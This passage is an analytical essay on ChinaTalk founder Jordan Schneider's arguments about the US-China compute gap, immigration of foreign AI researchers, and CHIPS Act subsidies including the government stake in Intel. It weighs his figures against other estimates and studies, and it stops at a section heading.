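# Jordan Schneider's arguments for US technology strategy, talent and industrial policy

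## Jordan Schneider and his measure of the US-China technology contest

Jordan Schneider is the founder and editor-in-chief of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology that has grown into a small think tank. He argues that the United States can keep its technological lead over China if it stays open to foreign scientists, pays for chip factories, builds a government able to run such programs, and finds enough electricity for AI data centers. He bases these proposals on his view that, over the long term, how much AI each country can run matters more than the quality of its best model.

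That makes compute the central term in his work. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialized chips in data centers, that developers use to train AI models and to run them for customers. Industrial policy is government action, such as subsidies or tax credits, to build up a chosen industry. One example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds US chip manufacturing and research. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on its staff, expertise, money and legal powers. A government can approve a chip subsidy but lack officials who can judge which company should get it.

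### Career and method

Schneider studied history at Yale and worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater. In 2017 he moved to Beijing for a master's degree in economics at Peking University's Yenching Academy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which lists him as a non-resident fellow, says he also worked at the Eurasia Group and at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. He started the ChinaTalk podcast in a university dormitory and returned to the United States around the start of the pandemic. About five researchers now work with him. ChinaTalk names Anthropic among its past funders, and American AI companies have a commercial interest in how far their Chinese rivals lag.

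Schneider has published a few essays, but he has expressed most of his views in speech, usually while interviewing others. His questions are a poor guide to his opinions. In one episode, he presented a guest with the case Huawei's "fanboys" would make for the company's chips, then later said he found the guest's opposing case convincing. He also changes his figures as he speaks and often admits that he has no good answer.

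### Why he counts chips

Schneider set out his premise most fully in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview with Sebastian Mallaby. AI needs algorithms, data and compute. Schneider expects the US and China to end up roughly even on algorithms and data, because China has able researchers, can pay people to label data, and can copy methods or steal a finished model. Compute is harder to copy. It also matters more after a model is finished than before, because serving a model to millions of users takes far more chips than training it. He therefore argues that a country's gains from AI depend on how much AI it can use.

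Schneider put the ratio at 10 or 12 to 1 against China early in the conversation and at 10 to 13 to 1 later. It compares China with the rest of the world, not just the United States. He expects it to hold for about five years, because an analyst can count each side's factories and chipmaking tools. Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's TSMC are on one side, and Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC are on the other.

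The previous autumn, a guest had examined the production side in more detail. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, multiplied the number of chips each side makes by the performance of each chip. Using Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, he calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia. Even with generous assumptions about defects, that would take 11 million silicon wafers, while TSMC's entire output is 17 million a year. Schneider called the case "very compelling" and added that China overtook the West in solar panels and electric cars when Western firms were weak or uninterested, whereas in AI chips it faces the industry that global capital is now pouring into.

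Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, supports the five-year forecast and does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. China's supply is growing, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China makes for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

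### What his own staff counted

Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent chips that Western firms design, so domestic production supplies only part of the computing power they use. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to add up the total in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's arithmetic speed as a number of Nvidia H100s.

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
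|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, rented over the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria compares this with a world total of about 20 million, which gives the rest of the world roughly six times China's compute, not ten. The ratio reaches 10 to 1 only if one excludes the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, yet Schneider told Mallaby that his figure included cloud access. At the top of Zakaria's range, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. Schneider's number is therefore at the favorable edge of his own organization's estimate for chips already installed, though it looks cautious as a forecast of future chip production.

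The count is uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, arrived at 2.8 million as well by working backward from how much AI people in China use. This agreement is limited support, because his total depends on the assumption that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10% the total doubles to 5.6 million, and at 30% it drops to 1.9 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 for smuggling, well above Zakaria's.

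Arithmetic speed is also an imperfect measure, and can understate or overstate the American advantage. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each, one with mostly advanced chips and the other with a far larger number of weak ones. The second cannot train the next generation of models because its chips wait too long for data from memory and from each other. For training, then, the ratio understates China's disadvantage. But China also bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are slow at arithmetic but have ample memory. Zakaria's method counts them as only 224,000 H100s, though he notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model. For serving models, the use Schneider says matters most, the ratio may therefore overstate the American advantage.

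### Mallaby's objections

Mallaby questioned the importance of the chip count more than the count itself. Chinese developers release most of their leading models as open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. An American firm can run Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on an American cloud, where China's chip shortage doesn't affect it. OpenAI or Anthropic then loses a sale that would have helped pay for research. Mallaby described open-weight release as China's counterweapon to US export controls on chips.

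Schneider agreed that free Chinese models are a serious long-term threat to the American labs' business, but he doubted that they give China much leverage over anyone. He said Chinese labs began giving models away because nobody would have paid for them, and Xi Jinping endorsed the practice only afterward. A user can swap one downloaded model for another, whereas a country that buys Huawei's telecom equipment is stuck with it. He also did not expect China to export the data centers that run the models, except perhaps to Europe, because it would need nearly all its chips at home.

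He went further with his staff that month, in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. He granted that development would probably slow if free Chinese models wiped out the profit in building models. But he argued that "the point of AI is not to make labs money" but to raise productivity, and that the world outside China would still have ten times as many AI agents at work, without paying the labs' markup. Zakaria answered that someone has to keep the labs alive, or everything that depends on them fails. Schneider replied that they would figure it out. That leaves a gap in his argument, since by his own estimate perhaps a third of the markup pays for research to improve the next model.

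Mallaby's other objection was that more compute cannot meet every threat. Better American models might find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, and no software patch can protect people in a shopping mall from an engineered virus. Schneider said he had no good answer on biological weapons and suggested that Mallaby ask another guest. On hacking, he argued that even if China's security services had a model as good as the best American one, they would have a tenth or a hundredth of the chips to run it on. He also hopes that as models grow, the hardware will become too expensive for anyone but governments to carry out serious attacks.

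The second hope is weak for now. In the staff discussion, Zakaria cited an estimate that running Kimi's newest model takes about a dozen chips and a couple of million dollars, which many criminal groups could afford. If the danger proves real, Schneider expects Beijing to realize this for itself, probably after its own accident, and to become easier to negotiate with.

When pressed, Schneider narrowed his claim. He said that over 10 to 20 years he would rather the United States had more compute than not, but that he was not promising safety over the next two or three. His evidence doesn't fit that longer period well. Counting factories supports a forecast of about five years, and China may have better chipmaking tools by the time the benefit he describes arrives.

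### The premise in late 2026

China has since gained ground on the measure that Schneider plays down. He told Mallaby that after ChatGPT's release in 2022 the best Chinese models were 18 months behind the best American ones, and that by July the gap was perhaps six months. In December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best downloadable model, a newer version of Kimi, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

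Zakaria had already asked Schneider in July why the gap in models is not widening if compute decides the contest and China has so much less of it. Schneider answered that a lab can follow closely with modest resources, by training on a rival's outputs, and still lack the chips to sell its model widely and spread it through an economy. Reporting from Beijing is consistent with this. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes compute shortages holding Chinese labs back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. The narrow gap does not refute Schneider's argument, but it does mean that the chip advantage has not kept American models far ahead. His case now rests on productivity gains, for which he offers the ratio but no measurement of output.

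Washington has moved to restrict the largest item in Zakaria's table. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), the rule is meant to stop restricted users from renting abroad what they cannot buy. Schneider's episode notes in *ChinaTalk* list license requirements for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and a cap on compute rented to Chinese firms. If the rule ended all such renting, Zakaria's figures would move from about 6 to 1 to about 10 to 1, close to the number Schneider has been using. But the rule does not apply inside the United States, according to the notes, so Chinese customers might rent in Northern Virginia instead.

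Mallaby's worry about revenue has gained support too. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that open models would take a growing share of repetitive, automated work. Schneider can reply that a Chinese model running on American chips makes an American company more productive, but he has left open whether the American labs can still pay for their research.

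### The two losses he fears most

The ratio compares China with everyone else, so much of the advantage belongs to countries other than the United States. Schneider made this point to McGuire, using the China scholar Rush Doshi's phrase "allied scale." The idea is that China alone cannot match the combined strength of European and Japanese toolmakers, factories in Taiwan and Korea, and American designers. This helps explain his 2025 warning in ChinaTalk's *How to Lose a Tech War*. Of all President Trump's policies, he was most worried that two would irreversibly harm national power: the weakening of US alliances and the country's declining appeal to top foreign talent.

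Distrust of Washington may already be doing the United States some harm. Mallaby told Schneider that Europeans were turning to Chinese models as a hedge because they no longer trust Washington. Schneider thought it odd to respond to distrust of America by trusting China, and said the logical course was for Europeans to build their own models. Losing talent would also weaken his assumption that algorithms even out between the two countries, since he says that they depend on how good each side's scientists are. Many of the scientists now working in the United States came from abroad, a large number of them from China.

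## Keeping and recruiting foreign scientists, including Chinese AI researchers

Schneider has written two signed pieces on foreign scientists, each soon after the Trump administration acted against foreign students. He published *How Bad US Immigration Policy Helps China Get Ahead* in ChinaTalk in July 2020. In 2025 he and Angela Shen, ChinaTalk's robotics and biotechnology analyst, wrote a Washington Post article that ChinaTalk reprinted in *How to Lose a Tech War*.

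Both pieces concern the route from a student visa to permanent residence. A foreign scientist typically arrives on a student visa and works for a time after graduating under Optional Practical Training (OPT). The next step is an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, and after that a green card, which grants permanent residence. Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* describes recent restrictions along this route. Schneider's main point is that students look ahead, so someone who doubts they will get the later visas may never apply for the first one.

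### What he argued in 2020 and 2025

In July 2020 Immigration and Customs Enforcement announced that foreign students could not legally stay in the country if their universities taught entirely online during the pandemic. Two weeks earlier the administration had stopped H-1B holders from entering. Schneider predicted that the two measures would change the plans of top students already in the country and would "without doubt" lower the quality of foreign applicants to American PhD programs. He expected little immediate damage but thought the loss would compound as future founders chose to study and start companies elsewhere.

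He also thought Beijing might try to recruit Chinese doctoral students before they finished their degrees. By his figures, about 5,000 Chinese nationals a year earned American PhDs in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM), and 90% of them intended to stay.

Before making the argument about China, Schneider wrote that it was "profoundly sad" that competition with China seemed to be the only reasoning that still persuaded people. He wrote as a fourth-generation immigrant whose partner, a first-generation immigrant, was directly affected by the ICE rule. He said that immigrants were worth more to America than their tuition, patents and the companies they start. So he would presumably still favor openness if the strategic case were weak.

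The 2025 article followed a month in which about 1,400 international students and scholars lost their visas or their official student records. Schneider and Shen wrote that some had done nothing worse than receive a traffic ticket that was later dismissed. They worried less about those 1,400 people than about others watching, such as families who now have to consider the chance that a student will be sent home before finishing an American degree. They reminded Trump that he had proposed automatic green cards for foreign graduates of American schools, but they endorsed no particular bill or number of visas. They advised admitting talented people, funding basic science and leaving researchers alone.

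### The figures in the Post article

Schneider and Shen wrote that international students make up about 42% of STEM PhD graduates in the United States, and that about 75% of them have been staying to work. For Chinese graduates, they put this stay rate at about 90%. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, give the same long-term figure for Chinese PhDs in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Chinese government statistics, which cover overseas students in general rather than American PhDs, show the share returning home rising from 25% in 2005 to 64% in 2018. The high stay rate is a good argument for admitting doctoral students, but a much weaker one for admitting undergraduates.

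In their article, Schneider and Shen also credit immigrants with 36% of American innovation in recent decades, citing a National Bureau of Economic Research study. That share includes the help immigrants give to other people's inventions, and it covers all immigrants, not only former students. They say immigrants co-founded 60% of top American AI companies, a figure that includes companies where only one of several founders came from abroad. Right after giving the share of PhDs, they say foreign students subsidize Americans by paying full tuition. But STEM doctoral students usually pay no tuition, so that benefit comes mainly from undergraduates and master's students.

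Their claim that immigrants do not take Americans' jobs has better support. NBER's *Fewer H-1B Visas Did Not Mean More Employment for Natives* (2017) summarizes a study of 2002 to 2009, when Congress let the annual H-1B cap fall from 195,000 to 65,000. Employers did not hire more US workers as a result.

### The 2004 cap as a test

Schneider's main evidence in his 2020 essay comes from that same fall in the cap. He quoted the academic Bill Kerr, who wrote that undergraduate enrollment from affected countries dropped by 14% and that applicants' scores on the SAT, the college admissions test, fell by about 20 points. Kerr concluded that doubt about getting a visa four or five years later had changed where people chose to study, and that the very best students were especially likely to go elsewhere.

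The test-score result matches Kato and Sparber (2010), in *Quotas and Quality*. They describe a student's choice with a simple inequality. A student of ability *a* applies to an American university only if

*p* × *B(a)* > *R(a)*

Here *p* is the chance of getting a work visa after graduation, *B(a)* is the value of an American career, and *R(a)* is the value of the best alternative elsewhere. The most able students lose the most when *p* falls, because they have the most to gain from an American career. They also have the best alternatives, but some would gain so much that they would come anyway. The theory alone therefore cannot determine who drops out.

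Because of US trade policy, citizens of Canada, Mexico, Chile, Singapore and Australia had access to other work visas, so the lower cap hardly affected them. The economists Kato and Sparber took SAT scores that students abroad sent to American colleges between 2000 and 2008. They measured how scores changed in the affected countries after October 2003 and subtracted the change in the five exempt countries, which removes the effect of anything that moved scores everywhere. Scores in the two groups had been rising at almost the same rate beforehand, 4% and 3.9%, so the comparison is reasonable. But about two-thirds of the score reports in the exempt group came from Canadians, so it is largely a comparison with Canada.

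They found a fall of roughly 20 points, or 1.5%, and Kato and Sparber (2013) kept the 1.5% estimate in the published version. The fall shrinks to about 10 points once they account for the month students took the test, and the drop in math scores remains but the drop in verbal scores disappears. At one highly selective university, applicants' math scores fell by 13 points, but the fall in their total scores was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

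Kerr's 14% must come from another source, because Kato and Sparber had no data on who enrolled. Shih (2016) estimated in *Labor Market Openness, H-1B Visa Policy* that the same cut lowered foreign enrollment by 10%, which is still a large response to a change in a visa that most of these students would not have needed for years.

The claim about the very best students is only partly right. The share of score reports from the top fifth of the ability range fell by 1.8 percentage points, but the share from the bottom fifth fell by 3.2. The middle of the range held up best. Top research universities also lost less than other institutions.

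A bigger problem is that Schneider used this evidence to forecast a decline in PhD applicants, but Kato and Sparber studied prospective undergraduates. They found that those who planned to go on to an advanced degree were not deterred. This did not surprise them, because a student does not need an H-1B to enter graduate school and universities that hire PhDs are exempt from the cap. Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado (2019), in *Settling for Academia?*, used the same five countries and found that the cap pushed foreign graduates into academic jobs, sometimes outside their own field. AI companies lose out when they cannot hire these graduates, but the country loses less than it would if the graduates left.

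Schneider could fairly answer that the newer measures are harsher. The 2003 cut threatened a job after graduation, while the 2025 revocations threatened the degree, and doctoral students are not exempt from revocation.

### The security case

In the Post, Schneider and Shen mentioned a Republican bill to close American schools to all Chinese students. They called it a long shot and said it would do the Chinese Communist Party's job for it. They said little about espionage, though the worry behind such proposals deserves a fuller answer.

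Tim Fist, a director at the Institute for Progress think tank, made part of this argument to Schneider in ChinaTalk's *Energy*. American companies are building models that they believe could shift the balance of military and economic power within a few years. If China steals a finished model, it gets the benefit of chips and electricity that the United States paid for. Good security is expensive, and a company that pays for it alone may fall behind rivals that do not. Fist therefore wanted the government to offer help with permits and loans in exchange for better security, including background screening to catch insider threats.

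Much of what China gains from its scientists abroad involves no theft, which makes it harder to stop. Some Chinese scholarships require students to return home after their degrees, and other students choose to return. Yang Zhilin earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon, wrote widely cited papers with leading researchers there, and went back to found Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, in 2023. People who want to bar Chinese students can argue that an American university trained the founder of one of America's most serious competitors. A background check would not have prevented this, since Yang broke no rule.

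Schneider replied to Fist that an American victory would depend on having "PRC [People's Republic of China] nationals working in these labs." He said there would be no American AI ecosystem if the FBI ran counterintelligence checks on every AI PhD from Berkeley. He then conceded that "there's some middle ground there" and changed the subject.

Schneider was answering a stricter policy than the one Fist proposed. Fist had not called for FBI checks on every graduate and had not mentioned nationality. Schneider also didn't say which jobs should require screening under his middle ground, whether companies or the government should do it, or what would count against an applicant. A workable rule has to distinguish having parents in Shanghai from having undisclosed funding from a Chinese university. Fist's remarks suggest one place to start, because he expects labs to use their most powerful models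 internally before releasing them, which would keep the number of people with access to the most valuable files fairly small. A lab could screen those people closely and leave its other researchers alone, though Schneider has not endorsed this approach.

His argument about the harm of casting suspicion widely has stronger support. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that began in 2018, prosecutors charged many researchers over their links to China. Only about a quarter of the cases involved an alleged intent to spy or steal secrets, according to reporting that the economist Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *Can we actually "brain-drain" China?*. Smith also cites a survey in which 42% of Chinese scientists said that the initiative and other FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay in the United States.

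### Can America drain China's talent?

Smith wants a large increase in skilled immigration, and cites several studies in which American innovation rose after foreign researchers arrived. He argues that this increase won't leave China short of scientists, because China is too big and trains new STEM PhDs faster than the United States does.

Schneider's own 2020 figures support this. If 90% of 5,000 Chinese PhDs stay in America each year, the United States keeps 4,500 people. Chinese universities were producing about 40,000 STEM PhDs a year at the time, so America's share was roughly one in ten. But head counts understate the loss to China. Schneider also reported that Chinese scientists at American and European universities publish far fewer papers than those in China but more of the highly cited ones. He added that it is hard to tell whether this reflects ability, funding, or better connections.

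Smith's other objection is that emigrants help the country they left. He cites research by Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman, who found that Chinese scientists abroad often write papers with colleagues in China and cite their work, and that this contributed to China's scientific rise between 2000 and 2015. Schneider had made a similar point about scientists who return and keep working with the people they met abroad. Smith argues that Washington helps a rival if it lets ideas flow to China, but drives the scientists away if it tries to stop them. He proposes offering asylum to Chinese scientists and engineers who want political freedom, because he thinks defectors are unlikely to send secrets home.

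This matters less for AI companies than for universities. Xie and Freeman studied published papers, which anyone can read, while a leading AI company keeps its most valuable methods secret. Schneider's argument holds even if China does not run short of talent, as long as the United States gains more from a Chinese researcher in California than China gains from that researcher's friendships in Beijing. He treats this as obvious, but while it is probably true for someone who stays for a whole career, it is much less clear for someone like Yang.

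### Who stayed, and who never came

Sheehan and Zhuang offer the best check on what Schneider predicted in 2020. Their sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, included 100 who had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

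That counts against Schneider's warning about top talent already in the country. The test is imperfect, because the government withdrew the ICE rule about a week after his essay, when universities had sued. But these researchers lived through the pandemic, visa delays and the China Initiative, and very few left. Losing ten is more serious than it sounds, because two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Even so, keeping all 100 out would have deprived American institutions of 87 leading researchers to deny China ten, some of whom would surely have done well without an American degree.

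Schneider's warning about foreign researchers who never come to the US has held up better, though the evidence is thin. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the Chinese-origin share of top authors rose from 29% to nearly half. The share of top authors working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang read this as a sign that more of China's best researchers now stay home from the start. Visa policy is one possible reason. Another is that China now has several places to work on leading models, compared with few ten years ago. The 2022 data predate the visa revocations of 2025, so they cannot measure the harm that Schneider and Shen feared.

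### Policy and enrollment in 2026

In September 2025, after the Post article, Trump also ordered a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Twenty states sued, and a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, struck down the fee in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July, an appeals court declined to suspend the ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The administration then proposed a regulation under which companies would pay about $103,000 for each person they sponsor (Bramwell, *Trump Devises New $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee After Court Defeat*, 2026).

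In September Trump also renewed the original order and added restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026). That left employers with a renewed order, a ruling against the old one and a proposed regulation. A rich AI lab can afford $100,000 for a researcher it badly wants, but a small company hiring a new graduate often cannot. Students choosing a university today also cannot know how much an employer would have to pay to hire them in four years.

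Some officials want fewer foreign graduates to stay. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) quote the head of the agency that decides immigration applications as wanting to make it "abundantly difficult" for students to expect to live and work in America after their visas expire. Trump has been less consistent. He has proposed 600,000 visas for Chinese students, though the law firm Akerman notes that he presented them as revenue for universities, not as a way to recruit talent.

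International enrollment has fallen more than the overall total suggests. American colleges hosted 1.1 million international students in 2025/26, down only 2.7%, according to Childs (2026), who announced the results of the annual Open Doors survey for the Institute of International Education. But that total includes 336,000 recent graduates working under OPT, whose number grew. Without them, enrollment fell by 8.3% and the number of graduate students by 13%, as 虎嗅网's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026) calculates from the same survey. The number of students from China fell by 4.3%, the sixth annual decline in a row, and China now sends half as many undergraduates as it did at its peak. The number of Indian graduate students fell by 34.4% in one year.

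The number of new international students is the earliest sign of a decline, and it fell by 17.7% that year, according to Nair (2026), in *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*. UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reports that a smaller survey of 809 institutions found a further 15% drop in fall 2026. The institutions blamed visa applications and travel restrictions, as well as cost and competition from other countries. These surveys count students but don't measure their ability, so they cannot show whether the best applicants are the ones staying away. A drop in master's students could also have little effect on AI research.

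If the smaller survey is representative, the two declines together would mean about 30% fewer new students than two years earlier. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026), in *Brain Freeze*, find that American universities are the main way the country recruits and keeps highly skilled STEM workers, so fewer students now should mean fewer such workers later. They also present survey evidence that the proposed restrictions would deter many students from coming and from staying. Two of the three work at the Institute for Progress, which favors more skilled immigration. Survey answers do not always predict what people do, but the fall in enrollment is consistent with these.

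## Chip subsidies and a government able to run them

The chip advantage Schneider counts on depends heavily on Taiwan. In ChinaTalk's *The CHIPS Act and National Security*, a 2024 interview, Ben Schwartz said Taiwan made 92% of leading-edge chips, the most advanced kind. Schwartz had been director for national security at the CHIPS Program Office, the Commerce Department team that awarded the CHIPS Act's manufacturing money. American factories made none of these chips when the act became law in August 2022. Schneider told Schwartz he was "completely convinced" that this could not last, then pressed him on whether Washington had chosen the right way to change it.

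### How the act pays for a fab

The act gave the office $39 billion to award company by company for chip factories, or fabs, mostly as grants. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company invested in a fab, which Congress raised to 35% in the 2025 tax law known as the Big Beautiful Bill. Another $11 billion went to research. Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS* gives the research figure as $13 billion because it includes workforce training.

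Any company with an eligible project can claim the credit, but officials decide who gets a grant, how large it is and what the company must do in return. Schwartz said a single fab can cost as much as $30 billion. Grants covered about 10% of a project on average, according to Todd Fisher, the office's first chief investment officer, in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026). If the whole cost of a $30 billion fab qualifies for the credit, the sums are as follows.

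| Support | Public money | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit alone | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 25% credit plus 10% grant | $10.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 35% credit alone | $10.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 35% credit plus 10% grant | $13.5 billion | $16.5 billion |

The higher credit alone is worth as much to a company as the old credit and an average grant together, and the company doesn't have to negotiate for it. Fisher said the increase will cost more than all the grant money his office had.

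The credit's simplicity leaves the government with less influence over what companies build, since a company that plans one fab simply gets a credit for that fab. With grants, an official who has $3 billion to offer can put a little toward the first fab and hold back the rest until the company commits to a second and a third. Mike Schmidt, who directed the office, describes this tactic in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*. Fisher said the aim with Taiwan's TSMC was three fabs, because a company that builds three will almost certainly build a fourth and then want six. The office also used grants to bring advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, to the United States. Companies had not planned to do that work there.

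To set the size of a grant, officials estimated the return a company needed to go ahead with a project, then calculated how much public money would raise the return to that level. The leading-edge companies asked for about $75 billion and got about $25 billion. Companies had an incentive to understate their expected profits, so the office also claimed a share of any profits far above the forecast.

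All this took time. Schmidt spent days in a conference room at TSMC's headquarters going over contract terms. A TSMC lawyer told him that Japan simply paid once the company sent proof of its investment. Funding a fab already under construction could mean checking the past wages of 20,000 workers who had left the site. Critics blamed the delays on the office's request for childcare plans, but Schmidt said he spent perhaps 30 minutes discussing childcare in hundreds of hours of negotiation. If he did it again, he would drop a quarter to half of the legal protections the government demanded.

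### Did the act cause the fab boom?

By early 2026 companies were building fabs in several states, and demand for AI chips was enormous. Schneider told Schmidt and Fisher that this outcome "wasn't necessarily baked in," and asked how much credit the incentives deserved. He considers the law's passage lucky, and said that if the years from 2018 to 2022 were replayed thirty times, Congress would pass it in two or three.

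Fisher agreed that the boom was not inevitable. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the act became law, and the office's planners had expected annual chip sales to reach a trillion dollars perhaps by 2030. Fisher now expects them to reach that level in 2026. Schmidt gave AI more of the credit. He said that once the AI boom began, companies were bound to build many fabs, and the act helped determine where. He added that the biggest buyers of chips are American, which would have drawn some fabs to the United States anyway.

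Both men are judging their own work. Scissors (2025) assesses the program from outside in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Spending on building computer and electronics factories rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion. It had been barely above $8 billion a year before the pandemic. Scissors calls the act "unambiguously successful" at drawing private investment but says it is too early to call it a smashing success. He objects to the Biden administration adding social goals, though he thinks they did little harm, and warns that other industries will now ask for the same treatment.

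These figures don't separate the act's effect from those of AI demand and the pandemic chip shortages. The American share of world production is a better test of Schmidt's claim, because a worldwide boom would raise construction everywhere without raising one country's share. On this measure the act looks good so far. Schmidt told Statecraft that five companies can make leading-edge chips and that all five are expanding in the United States, while no other place has more than two of them. Fisher expects the country to make 20% of the world's leading-edge processors by 2030, up from zero.

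The size of the investment is less certain. Schwartz cited an industry association's estimate of $264 billion and a White House figure of $640 billion, and suggested that the true figure was in between. In a note added to the transcript, Schneider said he wouldn't treat the association's number as a minimum, because the association had every reason to make the law look successful. He added that the total was clearly in the hundreds of billions.

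He also suggested that chip companies may have made their most recent pledges because the Trump administration was frightening them "in a way that nice subsidies never did," though he allowed that it might be better not to open that box. TSMC has raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion since it signed its deal with the office. Fisher attributed the increase to higher demand. Schmidt recalled that his team once knew a company had business pending with the export-control bureau and could have used this to extract a larger investment. The office's lawyer said, "We don't do that." Schmidt still thinks the rule was worth keeping, but he wonders whether the team was too fastidious.

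### The government's stake in Intel

Intel is the only American company that can make leading-edge processors. It has mostly made chips it designed itself, but it wants to become a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's CHIPS Act grants into a government stake of about 10%. TBPN's *Intel Theories* collected reactions to the deal.

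Schneider was in favor. He said Intel could survive only with government support, and that Trump would care about the company only if he had a share of the gains. Trump would then have to stay interested long enough to bully some real customers into using Intel.

Schmidt and Fisher opposed the deal in the Wall Street Journal, arguing that the grants were meant to give taxpayers security rather than a profit, and that Intel's foundry lacked customers, not money. They also argued that taking shares in return for the grants would raise Intel's costs and make chip policy more political. Fisher later told Schneider that he preferred a claim on unusually high profits, which protects taxpayers without giving officials shares or votes in a company.

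Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared the pressure that Schneider hoped for. He wrote that other companies might buy inferior chips from Intel to stay out of trouble, and that the White House could withhold tariff relief or export licenses from those that refused. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, accepted many of Lincicome's objections but still called the stake "the least bad option." He argued that a foundry needs customers to survive, but no customer will design a chip for a foundry that might close. Thompson thought government ownership could reassure customers that Intel would stay in the business. He also considered it reckless to depend entirely on TSMC and Samsung, whose headquarters and engineers are close to China.

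More than a year later, the foundry is growing but still losing money. Its revenue rose 58% to $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026), but that includes sales to Intel's own divisions. It lost $1.9 billion (Hsiao, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026). Intel's shares fell by as much as 30% the day after the results (Europa Press, *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares*, 2026).

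On November 18 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A, its advanced manufacturing process. Stan (2026) reports in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the customer will use an improved version, 18A-P. Intel did not name the customer or explain how the agreement differs from one in August with Socionext, a Japanese chip designer. It also has not disclosed the size of the order or when mass production will start, according to 박 (2026) in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*. Intel (2026) announced the same day that Microsoft will use its packaging technology under a separate deal. In December Intel's finance chief said that some foundry customers were considering buying shares or paying in advance, but that the company did not need to raise money, according to Shilov (2026) in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments,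 CFO reveals*.

Customers arrived after the government bought a stake in Intel, which Schneider can cite as support. But no public evidence shows that the stake or pressure from Trump brought them, and a shortage of capacity at TSMC could have done so instead. An order of unknown size from an unnamed company is also weak evidence of whether the foundry can support itself. Intel's comfortable finances fit Schmidt and Fisher's diagnosis, though they may be partly due to the government's money.

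### Who should choose the industries

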